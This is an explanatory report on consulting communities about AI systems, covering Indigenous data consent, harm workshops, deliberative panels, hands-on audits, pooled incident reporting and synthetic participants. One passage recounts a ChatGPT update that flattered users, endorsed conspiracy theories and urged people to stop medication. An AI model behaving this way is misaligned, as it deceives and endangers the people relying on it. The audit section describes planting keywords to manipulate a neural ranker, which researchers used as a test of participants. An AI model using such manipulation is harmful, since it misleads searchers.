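An agency that needs to save money should reduce the number of participants or sessions before it cuts interpreters or independent facilitation, because it will learn more from 16 people who can speak freely than from 24 who cannot.

### Indigenous consent and data

Some groups are entitled to more than good facilities. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, states should consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before taking measures that may affect them. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision and with enough time for the community's own process, and "informed" means the community understands what it is agreeing to. The declaration is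 not a treaty, and governments disagree about whether it gives Indigenous peoples a veto.

This right belongs to the people as a whole. An organisation that collects 24 signed forms has permission from 24 individuals to record them, but it does not have the people's consent, however carefully it worded the forms.

Two sets of principles extend this idea to data. The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the most demanding of these, because a community that holds the recordings does not have to trust a company to delete them. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) adds that a community may prefer that a system not recognise or record certain speech, to protect its customs or avoid surveillance.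 A community consulted only on how to make recognition more accurate has no opportunity to express that preference.

A project on Aboriginal English, the variety of English that most Indigenous Australians speak, shows how far one company has gone towards these principles. Voice technology often misunderstands people who speak Aboriginal English. Rodriguez Louro (2025) reports in *‘We gotta act white’* that when one woman asked a device to call her sister, it rang an old boss. Google and the University of Western Australia set out to improve speech recognition for these speakers. In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) describe how the project involved Aboriginal people. This account comes from the project's own researchers, though they are open about its limits.

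The researchers approached Aboriginal scholars to serve on an advisory committee before securing the funding. They also had to decide how to collect speech. In earlier work, two of them had used *yarning*, an Indigenous form of group storytelling. Yarning suits people who find direct questions awkward or offensive. It also avoids a problem that could affect any consultation, where some Indigenous people agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question. But it had drawn out stories of dispossession and suicide, which the researchers kept closed to outsiders. Google would use the new recordings, so the team and the committee chose prompts on general topics instead, and an Indigenous-owned company designed them. People record themselves at home, and Indigenous research assistants check the recordings and delete anything culturally unsafe before others receive them.

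Participation also changed what counts as a correct transcript. The usual error measure counts "Blak" in place of "Black" as an error, although some Indigenous people deliberately use that spelling. The team planned to build accepted variants into the measure and to interview community members about which errors matter.

Indigenous control is weaker, because Google funded the project and set its goal. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from having full control. The university negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural property, but it commits the parties only to work together to agree how far Australian protocols should apply. *A partnership to improve speech technology for First Nations voices* (Hutchinson, 2025) states that the university leads Indigenous governance of the data. Yet the team expects to make the recordings openly available, subject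 to the committee's advice. The committee cannot recover every copy once people have downloaded the recordings, so protection has to come mostly from consent at the beginning and the checks before release.

Google planned to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, though it might take longer, according to SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English*. The team has changed how it collects and handles speech, but the published account covers the project's design, so the benefit to speakers is still unproven.

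### Disabled people, children and migrants

The UN disability convention requires governments that have joined it to consult closely with disabled people, including children, through the organisations that represent them. In Britain, equality law requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments. An agency there must therefore provide an interpreter for a deaf participant where that is reasonable, and should not present this as a favour.

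These organisations may want control over data as well as a say in a single system. Three of them explored licences in *Terms of Care* that would let disabled people set conditions on how others use their data. OCAP shares this aim. Such a licence would change an AI system only if its developers accepted the terms.

Children have a right under the UN children's convention to express their views on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. An organiser normally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and should accept a child's refusal even if the parent has agreed. MRC advises giving vouchers to children under 14, avoiding school days unless the school is involved, and covering the costs of any parent who comes along. A child may speak less freely with that parent in the room, so the facilitator should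 offer a choice of trusted adult and watch for children who look at an adult before answering.

Migrants have no comparable general right to be consulted, although European and British data protection law covers them whatever their immigration status. Accepting a fee can be risky for someone whose visa restricts work, so the organiser should get immigration advice before offering one. The organiser should not ask about immigration status unless the consultation depends on it, and a migrant organisation can keep the participants' names. If only people with secure status come, the precautions have probably not convinced others that it is safe to take part.

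### Does consultation burden people who have already been harmed?

Many people object that consultation gives more work to those who already have the least time and money. Partnership on AI uses the term *participation fatigue* for the exhaustion of people whom organisations repeatedly ask for help, including those who must keep retelling experiences such as poverty or assault. Its *Guidance for Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* adds that participants may feel exploited if their ideas substantially improve a product and they gain nothing from it.

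Payment solves only part of this problem. Agencies can also read what communities have already documented and share their results with one another, so that people who have described how late payments led to rent arrears don't have to do it again for the next project. Partnership on AI also argues that organisations should not ask people to help design products that actively harm them.

Failing to consult people can also burden them, since a wrongful refusal and months of appeals are worse than nine paid hours of consultation. But the person who gives up the nine hours may not be the one who avoids the appeal, and the agency wastes her time if it ignores her answers. The burden of consultation is therefore a good reason to consult less often and more carefully, but not to leave the decision to people who have never claimed a benefit.

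### Does a group have one voice?

The other common objection is that consulting "the disabled community" or seeking "the Indigenous view" hides disagreements within the group and favours whoever already leads it. Some Indigenous communities, for example, may not want a system to record certain speech, while Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, challenge the assumption that ancient cultures must be static. It would be wrong to treat the view of Woolagoodja, a Dambimangari Traditional Owner, as everyone's, or to dismiss it because others disagree.

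Organisers can hold separate sessions for people who might not speak freely together, such as women and the male elders of their community. They can also report disagreements instead of combining them into a single view. For example, a blind claimant may want to appeal by phone and a deaf claimant in writing. If organisers report only that "disabled people want accessible appeals", the person designing the form won't know that both options are needed.

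Taken too far, the objection that members disagree would make collective rights impossible, because no people agrees on everything. An Indigenous governing body can give or refuse consent under its own rules without every member's support, just as a parliament can pass a law. An agency should report the dissent it hears, but it should not use that dissent to pick the faction that agrees with the agency.

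## Ways of drawing out impacts before and after launch

A team consulting a community can give people a list of risks and ask which ones worry them. This shows how much people care about known impacts, but it rarely reveals unforeseen ones, because the team wrote the list. Asking open questions and letting people try the system are better ways to find unforeseen impacts, though the answers take longer to collect and are harder to compare.

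| Method | Rough size and time | Materials | Output | Typical failure | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | One person, an hour | A few open questions, a sample letter or screen | A detailed account of what happened and what it led to | The interviewer steers the answers | Unforeseen impacts |
| Focus group | Six to eight people, 90 minutes | The same, plus discussion prompts | Shared problems and disagreements | Confident people dominate | Unforeseen impacts |
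| Structured harm workshop | 4 to 16 people, 90 minutes to a day | Scenarios and a worksheet | A grid of who might suffer what | People fill in boxes instead of thinking | Known impacts and whom they affect |
| Deliberative panel | Groups of about eight, half a day | A balanced briefing and polls | Ratings and conditions for use | People discuss only the risks in the briefing | Known impacts |
| Hands-on audit | Four to nine people, half a day | A working version and test tasks | Examples of faults | People trust a system that seems competent | Both |
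| Reporting channel | Anyone affected, for as long as the system runs | A form, a phone line | Patterns across many reports | People don't know it exists | Unforeseen impacts that have already happened |

It usually makes sense to start with an open method, add the concerns it reveals to the team's list, and then use a closed method to find out how many people share each one. If the closed method comes first, participants will already have the team's list in mind during the open one.

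### Interviews and focus groups

A good interview starts with the person's life before turning to the system. Someone who has asked for an advance on her benefits might describe the last time day by day, including when she applied, when the money came and whom she phoned in between. The interviewer asks what each delay or letter led to, then explains what the system would do and asks what might have gone differently with it. If the interviewer starts by describing a model and its risks, the interviewee will probably talk about those risks and may never mention that her electricity meter ran out of credit on the second day.

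After an interview, two members of the team separately read the notes, mark every effect the person mentioned and compare the results with the list the team wrote before the consultation. The team can stop when several interviews in a row add nothing new, but it should first check whom it has interviewed. Ten claimants from one advice centre may soon start repeating one another but tell the team little about claimants who never use one.

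In a focus group, people jog one another's memories. When one woman mentions an odd letter, the group may discover that four of the eight people in the room received it. But few people will tell seven strangers that they borrowed from a loan shark, and one confident speaker can set the direction for everyone. It helps if participants write down their own answers before anyone talks. Even then, the number of people who agree is a poor guide to how common a problem is.

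Companies seldom use either method to hear from people outside their usual contacts. In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, practitioners had involved experts in the system's field (23%) about twice as often as affected people who do not use the system. When teams did involve outsiders early, they held only a few small consultations.

### Structured harm workshops

Many workshops use an *ethical matrix*, a grid that ethicists first developed to assess biotechnology in food production. The rows list the people involved, and the columns list things that could go wrong. Participants fill each cell with the harm they expect. The grid makes a group consider combinations it might otherwise skip, such as how a misleading data field would affect an applicant's carer.

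In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) turned the matrix into a questionnaire about two imaginary systems, one that diagnoses disease and one that screens job applicants. They took five types of bias from earlier research and used GPT-4 to suggest stakeholders and draft short scenarios. For each system they kept four stakeholders: the patient or applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company.

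The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. A harm entered the matrix if at least half of the respondents chose it. If none reached half, the most popular one was included, along with any close runners-up. A separate list for marginalised groups covered only harms to how society sees or treats a group's identity.

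| Type of bias in the diagnosis system | What goes wrong | Top choice for a patient | Top choice for marginalised patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out some kinds of patient | Worse health or well-being (60%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Measurement | The data contain a poor stand-in for what matters | Worse health or well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%) |
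| Algorithmic | The model's design causes more errors for some groups | Worse health or well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Evaluation | The test cases do not resemble the real patients | Worse health or well-being, and lost opportunities (56% each) | Alienation (44%) |
| Deployment | Staff use the system in a way its designers did not intend | Worse health or well-being (47%) | Stereotyping (42%) |

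The survey's less popular answers are more interesting than the predictable one, that a bad diagnosis can damage a patient's health. For measurement bias, 63% of respondents also chose denying people the chance to say who they are, which a team picking a convenient data field might well not have considered.

The statistical evidence linking particular biases to particular harms is weak. The researchers tested whether respondents' choice of harm depended on the type of bias, separately for each of the eight stakeholders. The link was clear for marginalised patient groups (*p* = 0.001). Four other results counted as significant only because the researchers set the threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Across these five cases, they identified 23 of 205 possible combinations of bias and harm that respondents had chosen unusually often, but chance alone would produce about ten. Only about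 16 people judged each scenario, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" where the scenario contained no violence. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

ECHO is best for checking who might suffer a known harm and which design choice to examine first. Its list of harms was fixed, so it could not have revealed a new kind. The researchers also recruited participants because they were students, not for any experience they may have had as patients or job applicants.

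*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held during EurIPS, a European AI conference, in 2025, where 16 queer participants identified possible impacts of AI systems themselves. They split into four groups of four, and each group studied a description of one kind of system: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot that makes money from personalised advertising, a model that removes sexual images from social media, or the paid labelling of hateful posts to train such models. Their worksheet had four categories of harm, borrowed from research on children's safety online. *Content* is what a system produces or removes, *conduct* is the behaviour it encourages, *contact* is the connections it creates or breaks, and *contract* is the terms people have to accept.

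The groups came up with specific, believable harms. Someone who tells the advertising chatbot about a gambling problem might start seeing casino promotions. Queer artists who cannot tell what the image model will remove may censor themselves. The therapy group also raised a possible benefit that a worksheet about harms could easily have missed. Visiting a therapist may be dangerous for a young person whose family is hostile, so even a flawed chatbot might do more good than harm.

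Each group had only 30 minutes to apply the four categories to five stages of a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. That makes 20 boxes at 90 seconds each, including the time to suggest remedies. Half an hour may be enough to list harms that people recognise from experience, which is what Pranav and colleagues wanted, but it leaves little time to work out how one harm leads to another. All four groups traced harms back to how developers defined the problem and collected data, but the researchers admit that the groups may have reached the same answer because they shared a worksheet. The researchers call the exercise an audit, but the participants had descriptions instead of products, so they could not check whether any real chatbot behaves this way. An organiser with only 30 minutes would do better to give each group four or five boxes.

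In another kind of workshop, participants map the organisation around a system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from industrial safety, which treats accidents as failures of control, to study a Dutch city's tool for assessing welfare eligibility. The tool applies the written rules of welfare law and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. Participants draw who instructs whom and who reports problems to whom, and the analyst then asks what happens if an instruction is wrong or a report never arrives. For example, if a rejected applicant's complaint goes to a department that never speaks to the people who maintain the rules, the same error will keep happening.

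The workshops identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the city's public algorithm register alone, including wrongful refusals, a decline in the tool's performance and decisions that people could not contest. It is easy to find more hazards than the register shows, because an entry is a short description, not an expert safety review. All eight participants were municipal staff, ombudsmen or members of civil society organisations, so claimants had only proxies. Those proxies probably knew more than most claimants about where complaints get stuck, but less about what it is like to wait for an answer.

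Past incidents can help a group that has run out of ideas. *Farsight* (2024) finds incident reports relevant to the application a developer is building. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match a new product. These tools can stop a team from repeating a recorded failure, but the records omit harms that nobody has reported. A synthetic participant, a language model that answers as if it belonged to a group, has the same limitation because it can draw only on other people's accounts.

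### Deliberative panels

A deliberative panel gives members of the public information about a system and time to discuss it before they judge it. In its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the British innovation charity Nesta describes using such panels to produce a label that shows officials how much confidence the public has in a particular tool. The tool was Consult, which a government team called i.AI had built to sort responses to public consultations into themes.

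An independent expert assessed Consult against a standard set of risks. Nesta turned the assessment into short videos, and i.AI checked the scripts for accuracy and balance. A recruitment agency then found 144 people broadly reflective of the UK public, who met in 18 small groups, half of them online. Participants received £70 online or £90 in person for a session of about three and a half hours. They watched the videos, answered polls and held nine discussions of five to 12 minutes each, or 45 to 108 minutes in total.

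By the end, 67% of participants agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process and 10% disagreed. Opinion was more divided on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, with 45% saying yes and 29% no. Human oversight was the most popular safeguard, chosen by 85%. More than three-quarters still worried that someone could manipulate the model after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it. An organisation can use figures like these to decide which known risk to work on next.

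The panels were less suited to finding new risks because participants rated seven that Nesta had chosen, which were presented in videos whose scripts the developer had reviewed. Participants still raised some points of their own. For example, several groups thought that telling people about the AI might discourage them from responding to a consultation, so Nesta advised organisations to monitor how many people respond and how varied the respondents are. i.AI may not have foreseen this impact, but confirming that would require a list of the impacts it had already considered.

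Most participants also knew little about government consultations, so they were judging a tool on behalf of people who do respond to them. For a second pilot, on Magic Notes, a tool that reduces social workers' paperwork, Nesta included people who use social care. The two pilots involved 281 people in 36 workshops, and both developers accepted all the recommendations. Some of the recommendations to i.AI were easy to accept because they asked it only to "explore" or "consider" changes. Nesta also reports that taking part increased people's trust in public-sector AI, but this doesn't show whether they identified the right risks.

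### Hands-on audits

People who try a system may notice things they would not have learned from a description of it. For a benefit-eligibility tool, an organiser could give participants made-up applications to alter. Participants might move the payday or add a lodger and see whether the result changes. Because the applicants are invented, nobody has to reveal anything about their own claim.

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried this with search engines in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They recruited 21 people on a university campus, paid them £40 each and ran three workshops of two and a half hours, with four, nine and eight participants. In each workshop, participants did a practice audit of TikTok, wrote on sticky notes what mattered to them in search results, and then used a search page the researchers had built on a copy of English Wikipedia. The page could rank articles by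 matching keywords or by using MonoT5, a neural model that compares meanings.

All participants first searched for "famous doctor". MonoT5 scored 1, the maximum, on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, while keyword ranking scored 0.09. Participants agreed that MonoT5's results were relevant, but they noticed imbalances that the score did not measure. One group wrote, "All dead? All men?" and added that most were European. When the researchers added filters to correct such imbalances, one participant compared them to sticking tape over a problem that had started much earlier. The researchers used these discussions to draw up four categories of impact: on what people know, on who is visible, on the search system's openness and security, and on society more widely.

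For the last task, the researchers had altered a biography that normally ranked 17th for the search "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which moved it into MonoT5's top five. Participants initially accepted the ranking, and one group called the results "quite relevant". They became suspicious only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. Although participants knew they were there to audit MonoT5, Rezk and colleagues think that watching it do well on a difficult search just beforehand had made them less critical.

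Organisers can check whether a group notices faults by planting one, such as a fictional applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects. If the group misses it, the organiser should not be reassured when the group finds nothing else wrong. Starting with an example in which the system fails also helps, so that participants do not learn to trust it first.

Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, points out that expert auditors often test only what they think of testing. But it also criticises schemes that invite the public to hunt for faults, because they leave individuals to investigate a system and build a case without the necessary knowledge. In a workshop, technicians can investigate whatever looks wrong to participants.

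### Do affected people see what experts miss?

In some cases, affected people clearly know things that developers do not. Care workers could have told the designers of home care apps that clients leave home to go shopping. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the release, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that users find problems developers do not know to look for.

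But people remember such cases because the users were right. A fair test would give the same system to affected people and to experts and compare what they found. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison and that the harms their participants named were already documented in research. Rezk and colleagues compared their participants' comments with a relevance score, which was not designed to detect bias. An expert looking for bias would also have noticed that the page was full of dead European men.

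Surveys show that experts and the public see AI differently, but not that either group sees it better. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs. The average risk rating was 19.3% among experts and 34.7% among the public.

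Participants answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted so that the lowest answer became −100% and the highest +100%. The percentages are therefore not probabilities or shares of people, and the gap between the groups is about 0.4 of a point on the original scale. The question was also about risk "for yourself personally". An AI researcher may well face less risk from AI than a 55-year-old office worker, so both could be right. The experts and the public also differed in their values. When judging whether a development was good or bad overall, experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave benefits about twice as much.

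The survey also asked people to predict how likely each development was within ten years, but it is too early to score their answers. Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people, which matters for consultation. The public sample was not made up of people affected by any particular system, so it cannot show what benefit claimants would notice about a benefits tool.

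No published study seems to have compared the harms that affected people predicted before a launch with the harms that later occurred. Researchers usually ask people to judge whether the predicted harms sound plausible. In the *Farsight* study, for instance, seven raters with experience of responsible AI judged the harms, and four of them had co-written the paper. Amsterdam's welfare model allows one informal comparison. The Participation Council was right to warn of discrimination, but the city could not have predicted from that warning which groups the pilot would wrongly flag more often.

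To compare how well affected people and experts predict harms, a proper study would need dated lists from both groups and someone independent to record what happened after launch. It would also need to count false alarms as well as correct predictions. Suppose ten harms occur. Claimants had predicted six of them in a list of 20, and experts had predicted five in a list of eight. The claimants found one more real harm, but they raised 14 false alarms to the experts' three. For a benefits tool, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting, because investigating one does much less harm than wrongly stopping a payment. If the team fixes a problem after a warning, the harm never occurs and the prediction looks wrong.

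### Pooling reports after launch

Some harms appear only once a system is in use, and one person's bad experience may be a fluke. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people report problems with a particular system and an organiser pools the reports until a pattern justifies action. The organiser decides in advance what kind of pattern would count and what action would follow. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

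The idea comes partly from the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Officials there look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, rather than treating any single report as proof. When doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, later analysis of the pooled reports helped to show that the added risk was mainly in younger men.

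The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This helps individual customers. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing them together. A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake if it corrected each wrong decision on appeal but never investigated why the appeals were similar.

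A scheme's strengths and weaknesses depend on who runs it. The developer can correct faults quickly but can also keep the findings to itself. An organisation that bought the system, such as a hospital collecting doctors' reports about an AI note-taker, can change how its staff use it and press the supplier for improvements. Outsiders have less information and often run out of money, but they can embarrass a company. One such project, FairFare, pooled ride-share drivers' pay data, which helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation.

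To find out whether a system harms one group more than others, the organiser can compare the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out the reasoning. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but 20% of reports, its members report twice as often as average. They may be suffering more harm, or they may just be readier to report it. So the calculation has to allow for both:

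*relative harm = (share of reports ÷ share of applicants) ÷ relative readiness to report*

"Readiness" here means the number of reports per harm, compared with the average. In the researchers' example, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and the organiser assumes the group is at most 1.25 times as ready to report as average. Dividing 1.75 by 1.25 gives 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If the group were 1.75 times as ready to report, the same figures would not be evidence of extra harm.

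A small number of reports can mislead. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, it has about a 26% chance of sending two or more of the first ten reports by luck, which is at least twice its share. With 100 reports, the chance of its sending 20 or more by luck is about one in 500. An organiser who checks dozens of groups every week is much more likely to see such a result by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use statistical tests designed for repeated checking, and adjust them for the number of groups. When they applied the method to existing data on mortgages and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem. Pooling reports can therefore speed up detection once people send them, but the researchers used existing data and did not have to persuade anyone to report.

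### Why few complaints may mean the channel has failed

People may not report a problem because the form is too long or they don't know it exists. Those who depend on the organisation may also be afraid to complain. The following example uses invented figures to show how this could hide a serious problem with a benefits tool.

| | Irregular pay | Regular pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
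| Payments wrongly delayed | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Share of those delayed who report it | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Reports | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Applicants with irregular pay are four times as likely as other applicants to have a payment wrongly delayed. Yet they make up 10% of applicants and file 10% of complaints, so comparing the two shares does not reveal the problem. A manager who saw only ten complaints from them in a year might conclude that the tool worked well for them.

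To find out, the agency, or preferably an independent organisation, could ring a random sample of applicants whose payments were late, including people who did not complain, and ask what happened and whether they reported it. Their answers would provide the estimate required for the formula of how likely each group is to report a problem. Advice charities and appeal records can also reveal problems that nobody reported on the official form.

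The channel should ask people what they experienced, not about AI. Very few people who request a Universal Credit advance would visit a web page headed "Report a problem with our AI", since most of them probably do not know about the model. Many more would see a line in every decision letter that asked whether the payment came late and gave a phone number. The agency could check afterwards which cases the model had flagged.

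### When to consult again

A consultation covers the system as it was at the time. In the Consult label, Nesta requires a new assessment if i.AI removes the step in which people check and approve the themes, if the tool starts making recommendations that affect how officials interpret the responses, or if technical changes make it less accurate, more biased or easier to manipulate. The last condition is harder to apply because somebody has to keep testing the tool to know whether it has been met.

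An agency with a benefits tool could write down similar triggers before launch, including some that depend on reports:

- The agency or supplier changes the model, the data, the threshold or the human checks.
- A group's share of reports passes an agreed multiple of its share of applicants, with enough reports to make luck an unlikely explanation.
- Several people describe a harm that is missing from the team's list.
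- Follow-up calls find many problems that nobody reported.

A single credible report of very serious harm, such as an eviction after a wrongly stopped payment, should lead to an immediate investigation, and to suspending the tool if necessary, without waiting for a pattern of reports.

The new consultation can be much smaller than the original, because the agency already knows roughly whom to ask. If the reports show that people with irregular pay wait longer, the agency can interview eight or ten of them. One may explain that her employer reports two months' wages at once, so on paper she earns too much one month and nothing the next.

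## Using AI to stand in for people or summarise them

Finding and interviewing ten people with irregular pay takes weeks, while a language model can produce ten invented interviews in a minute. A team short of time can prompt the model to answer as if it were an affected person, but this replaces the people, so the team consults nobody. The team can also save time by asking real people and using the model to sort their answers.

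### Asking a model instead of a person

A team creates a *synthetic participant* by describing a person in a prompt to an AI model. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) used a typical prompt that gave the model a person's age, sex, country, education level and social class, and asked how that person would answer a survey question. A benefits agency could describe a 43-year-old mother with irregular pay and ask the model what would worry her about a tool that checks claims. By varying the details, the agency could create a hundred synthetic claimants within hours.

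Synthetic participants would also be very cheap. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, generated about 80,000 invented people for roughly $450 in computing fees. Synthetic participants need no interpreters or childcare, and they have no welfare benefits that taking part could put at risk.

Ivetta and colleagues compared six models' answers to 15 questions on living standards and economic views with people's answers from a survey in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The model's average differed significantly from the human average in 85 of 90 comparisons. The average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the population's average than the synthetic data was in 61% of cases, and the average of 16 people was closer in over 86%. Average opinion is also easier to predict than the unusual experiences that people need to find when looking for harms.

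Newer models had similar trouble imitating individuals. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 673 American adults to rate how engaging they found short videos. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the same videos and a profile of each person. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, both models scored 0.14 with the people they were imitating, while humans scored 0.29 with each other. Adding three real people's answers to the prompt raised Qwen's score to 0.19 and Gemini's to 0.23, which closed more than half of Gemini's gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved Gemini's score.

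The models also got differences between people wrong. Women in the study found the videos more engaging than men did, but both models understated this difference. They also produced higher ratings for younger viewers than for older ones, although real ratings did not differ significantly by age. Qwen's ratings varied much less than the human ones and barely changed when the profiles were shuffled at random. Rating Instagram videos is very different from describing experiences of claiming benefits, but the same fault would be serious in a consultation, because a team that simulated 40 disabled claimants might get 40 similar answers and mistake them for a consensus.

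Simulation can also work worst for people who already have less say. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real people and GPT-4o each played customers asking an AI shopping assistant for help. The researchers recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country. The average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

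If a team lets the model invent the participants, it may get stereotypes. Amidei and colleagues gave five models from 2024 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set. About 99% of the people GPT-4o described were white, and only about four in 8,260 were Black. When the researchers changed the answers to maximise "psychoticism", a trait associated with coldness and impulsivity, the share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94%. A team can avoid the racial skew by specifying each participant's ethnicity, but that does not stop the model from giving participants stereotyped opinions.

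Models released since these studies may do better, but a team shouldn't assume so. GPT-4o was newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, but the population it invented was even whiter than GPT-3.5's, which was 89% white. Before relying on a new model, a team would need to test it against real people from the group it wants to imitate, which would mean finding some people it could ask directly.

### What an accurate simulation would still lack

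In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a model's lack of class, race or nationality could be an advantage. Because it has learned from the writing of so many kinds of people, it might offer a "view from everywhere". Neuman accepts, however, that a model has no direct experience of hunger or discrimination and is not materially affected when taxes rise or jobs disappear.

That detachment might help someone who wants impartial advice about justice, but affected people have standing in a consultation because the consequences fall on them. They can object on their own behalf, refuse to cooperate until something changes, and come back a year later to ask what the organisation did. An agency that predicts claimants' objections has still not answered to any claimant, just as an employer that perfectly predicts a union's demands still has no agreement with the union.

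Members of the Participation Council put their names to its three objections to Amsterdam's welfare model, and one member later discussed the objections with journalists. A good AI model could probably have written the same objections, but officials could then have deleted the file or changed the prompt until they got milder ones.

Amsterdam overrode the Council despite its standing, which shows the weakness of consultation without power. Simulation would make this problem worse, because real participants at least learn that the system exists and can warn others. Simulation may also fail to meet the GDPR's duty to seek people's views, because a language model is neither one of the people whose data the organisation will process nor their representative.

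### Using simulation to prepare

These objections are much weaker if real people will still be consulted. For example, a team can use a model to find ways its draft questions might be misread, or let a new interviewer practise on the model. Shrestha and colleagues recommend simulation for refining a study's procedures and spotting possible risks, but not for replacing participants.

A model can also help a team write its first list of harms. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a system that starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator, and uses a language model to identify other stakeholders. It simulates each stakeholder and shares the risks they raise with others through a network. It can then prioritise risks from roles that link otherwise separate groups. For a companion chatbot, a simulated parent raised the risk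 that a child would rely on it too heavily and make fewer real friends.

To test whether such lists help people, the researchers recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started from risks written by AI practitioners, and six from the same number of simulated risks. Each team then worked out what each consequence might lead to. Teams with the simulated list found 21.1 risks on average, and the others found 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones.

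This result is promising for a brainstorming aid, but there were only 11 teams, so a few talkative ones could account for much of it. The comparison also counted risks without checking whether they were real. In a separate test, the simulations produced matches for only 108 of the 244 risks that 45 practitioners had thought of. Zhou and colleagues say that organisations must not give the system's output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

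A team that uses such a system should add the results to its own dated list before the consultation begins, so that nobody later credits the consultation with revealing an impact that was already in the system's output.

### How Consult sorts real answers

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI (i.AI) built Consult, the tool that Nesta's public panels assessed, to help officials analyse the responses. Demand already exceeds capacity, and the government plans to roll the tool out fully across departments in 2027, according to its guidance page *Consult* (2026).

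Consult first groups similar answers to each question and proposes a list of themes. Officials merge, split, add or remove themes and approve the list. A language model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to every answer, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears. Officials' changes can matter a great deal. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures in which the tool put all legally protected characteristics into one theme. Officials split it so that they could see disability, age and the other characteristics separately.

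The usual accuracy measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's themes that are correct with the share of the correct themes that it found. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and the tool assigns only A, the theme it assigned is correct but it found only half of the correct themes, so its F1 score for that answer is 0.67. The evaluators average these scores over all the answers.

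The table includes a similar tool that the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool's results come from the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

| Test | Comparison | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Consult and a reviewer who saw its themes | 0.76 |
| An earlier consultation | Two reviewers | 0.81 |
| DWP disability benefits | Consult and a reviewer who saw its themes | 0.82 |
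| DWP disability benefits | Two reviewers | 0.71 |
| Transport, 11 questions | The transport tool and people who had not seen its themes | 0.75 |
| Transport, 7 questions | The transport tool and reviewers who corrected its themes | 0.93 |

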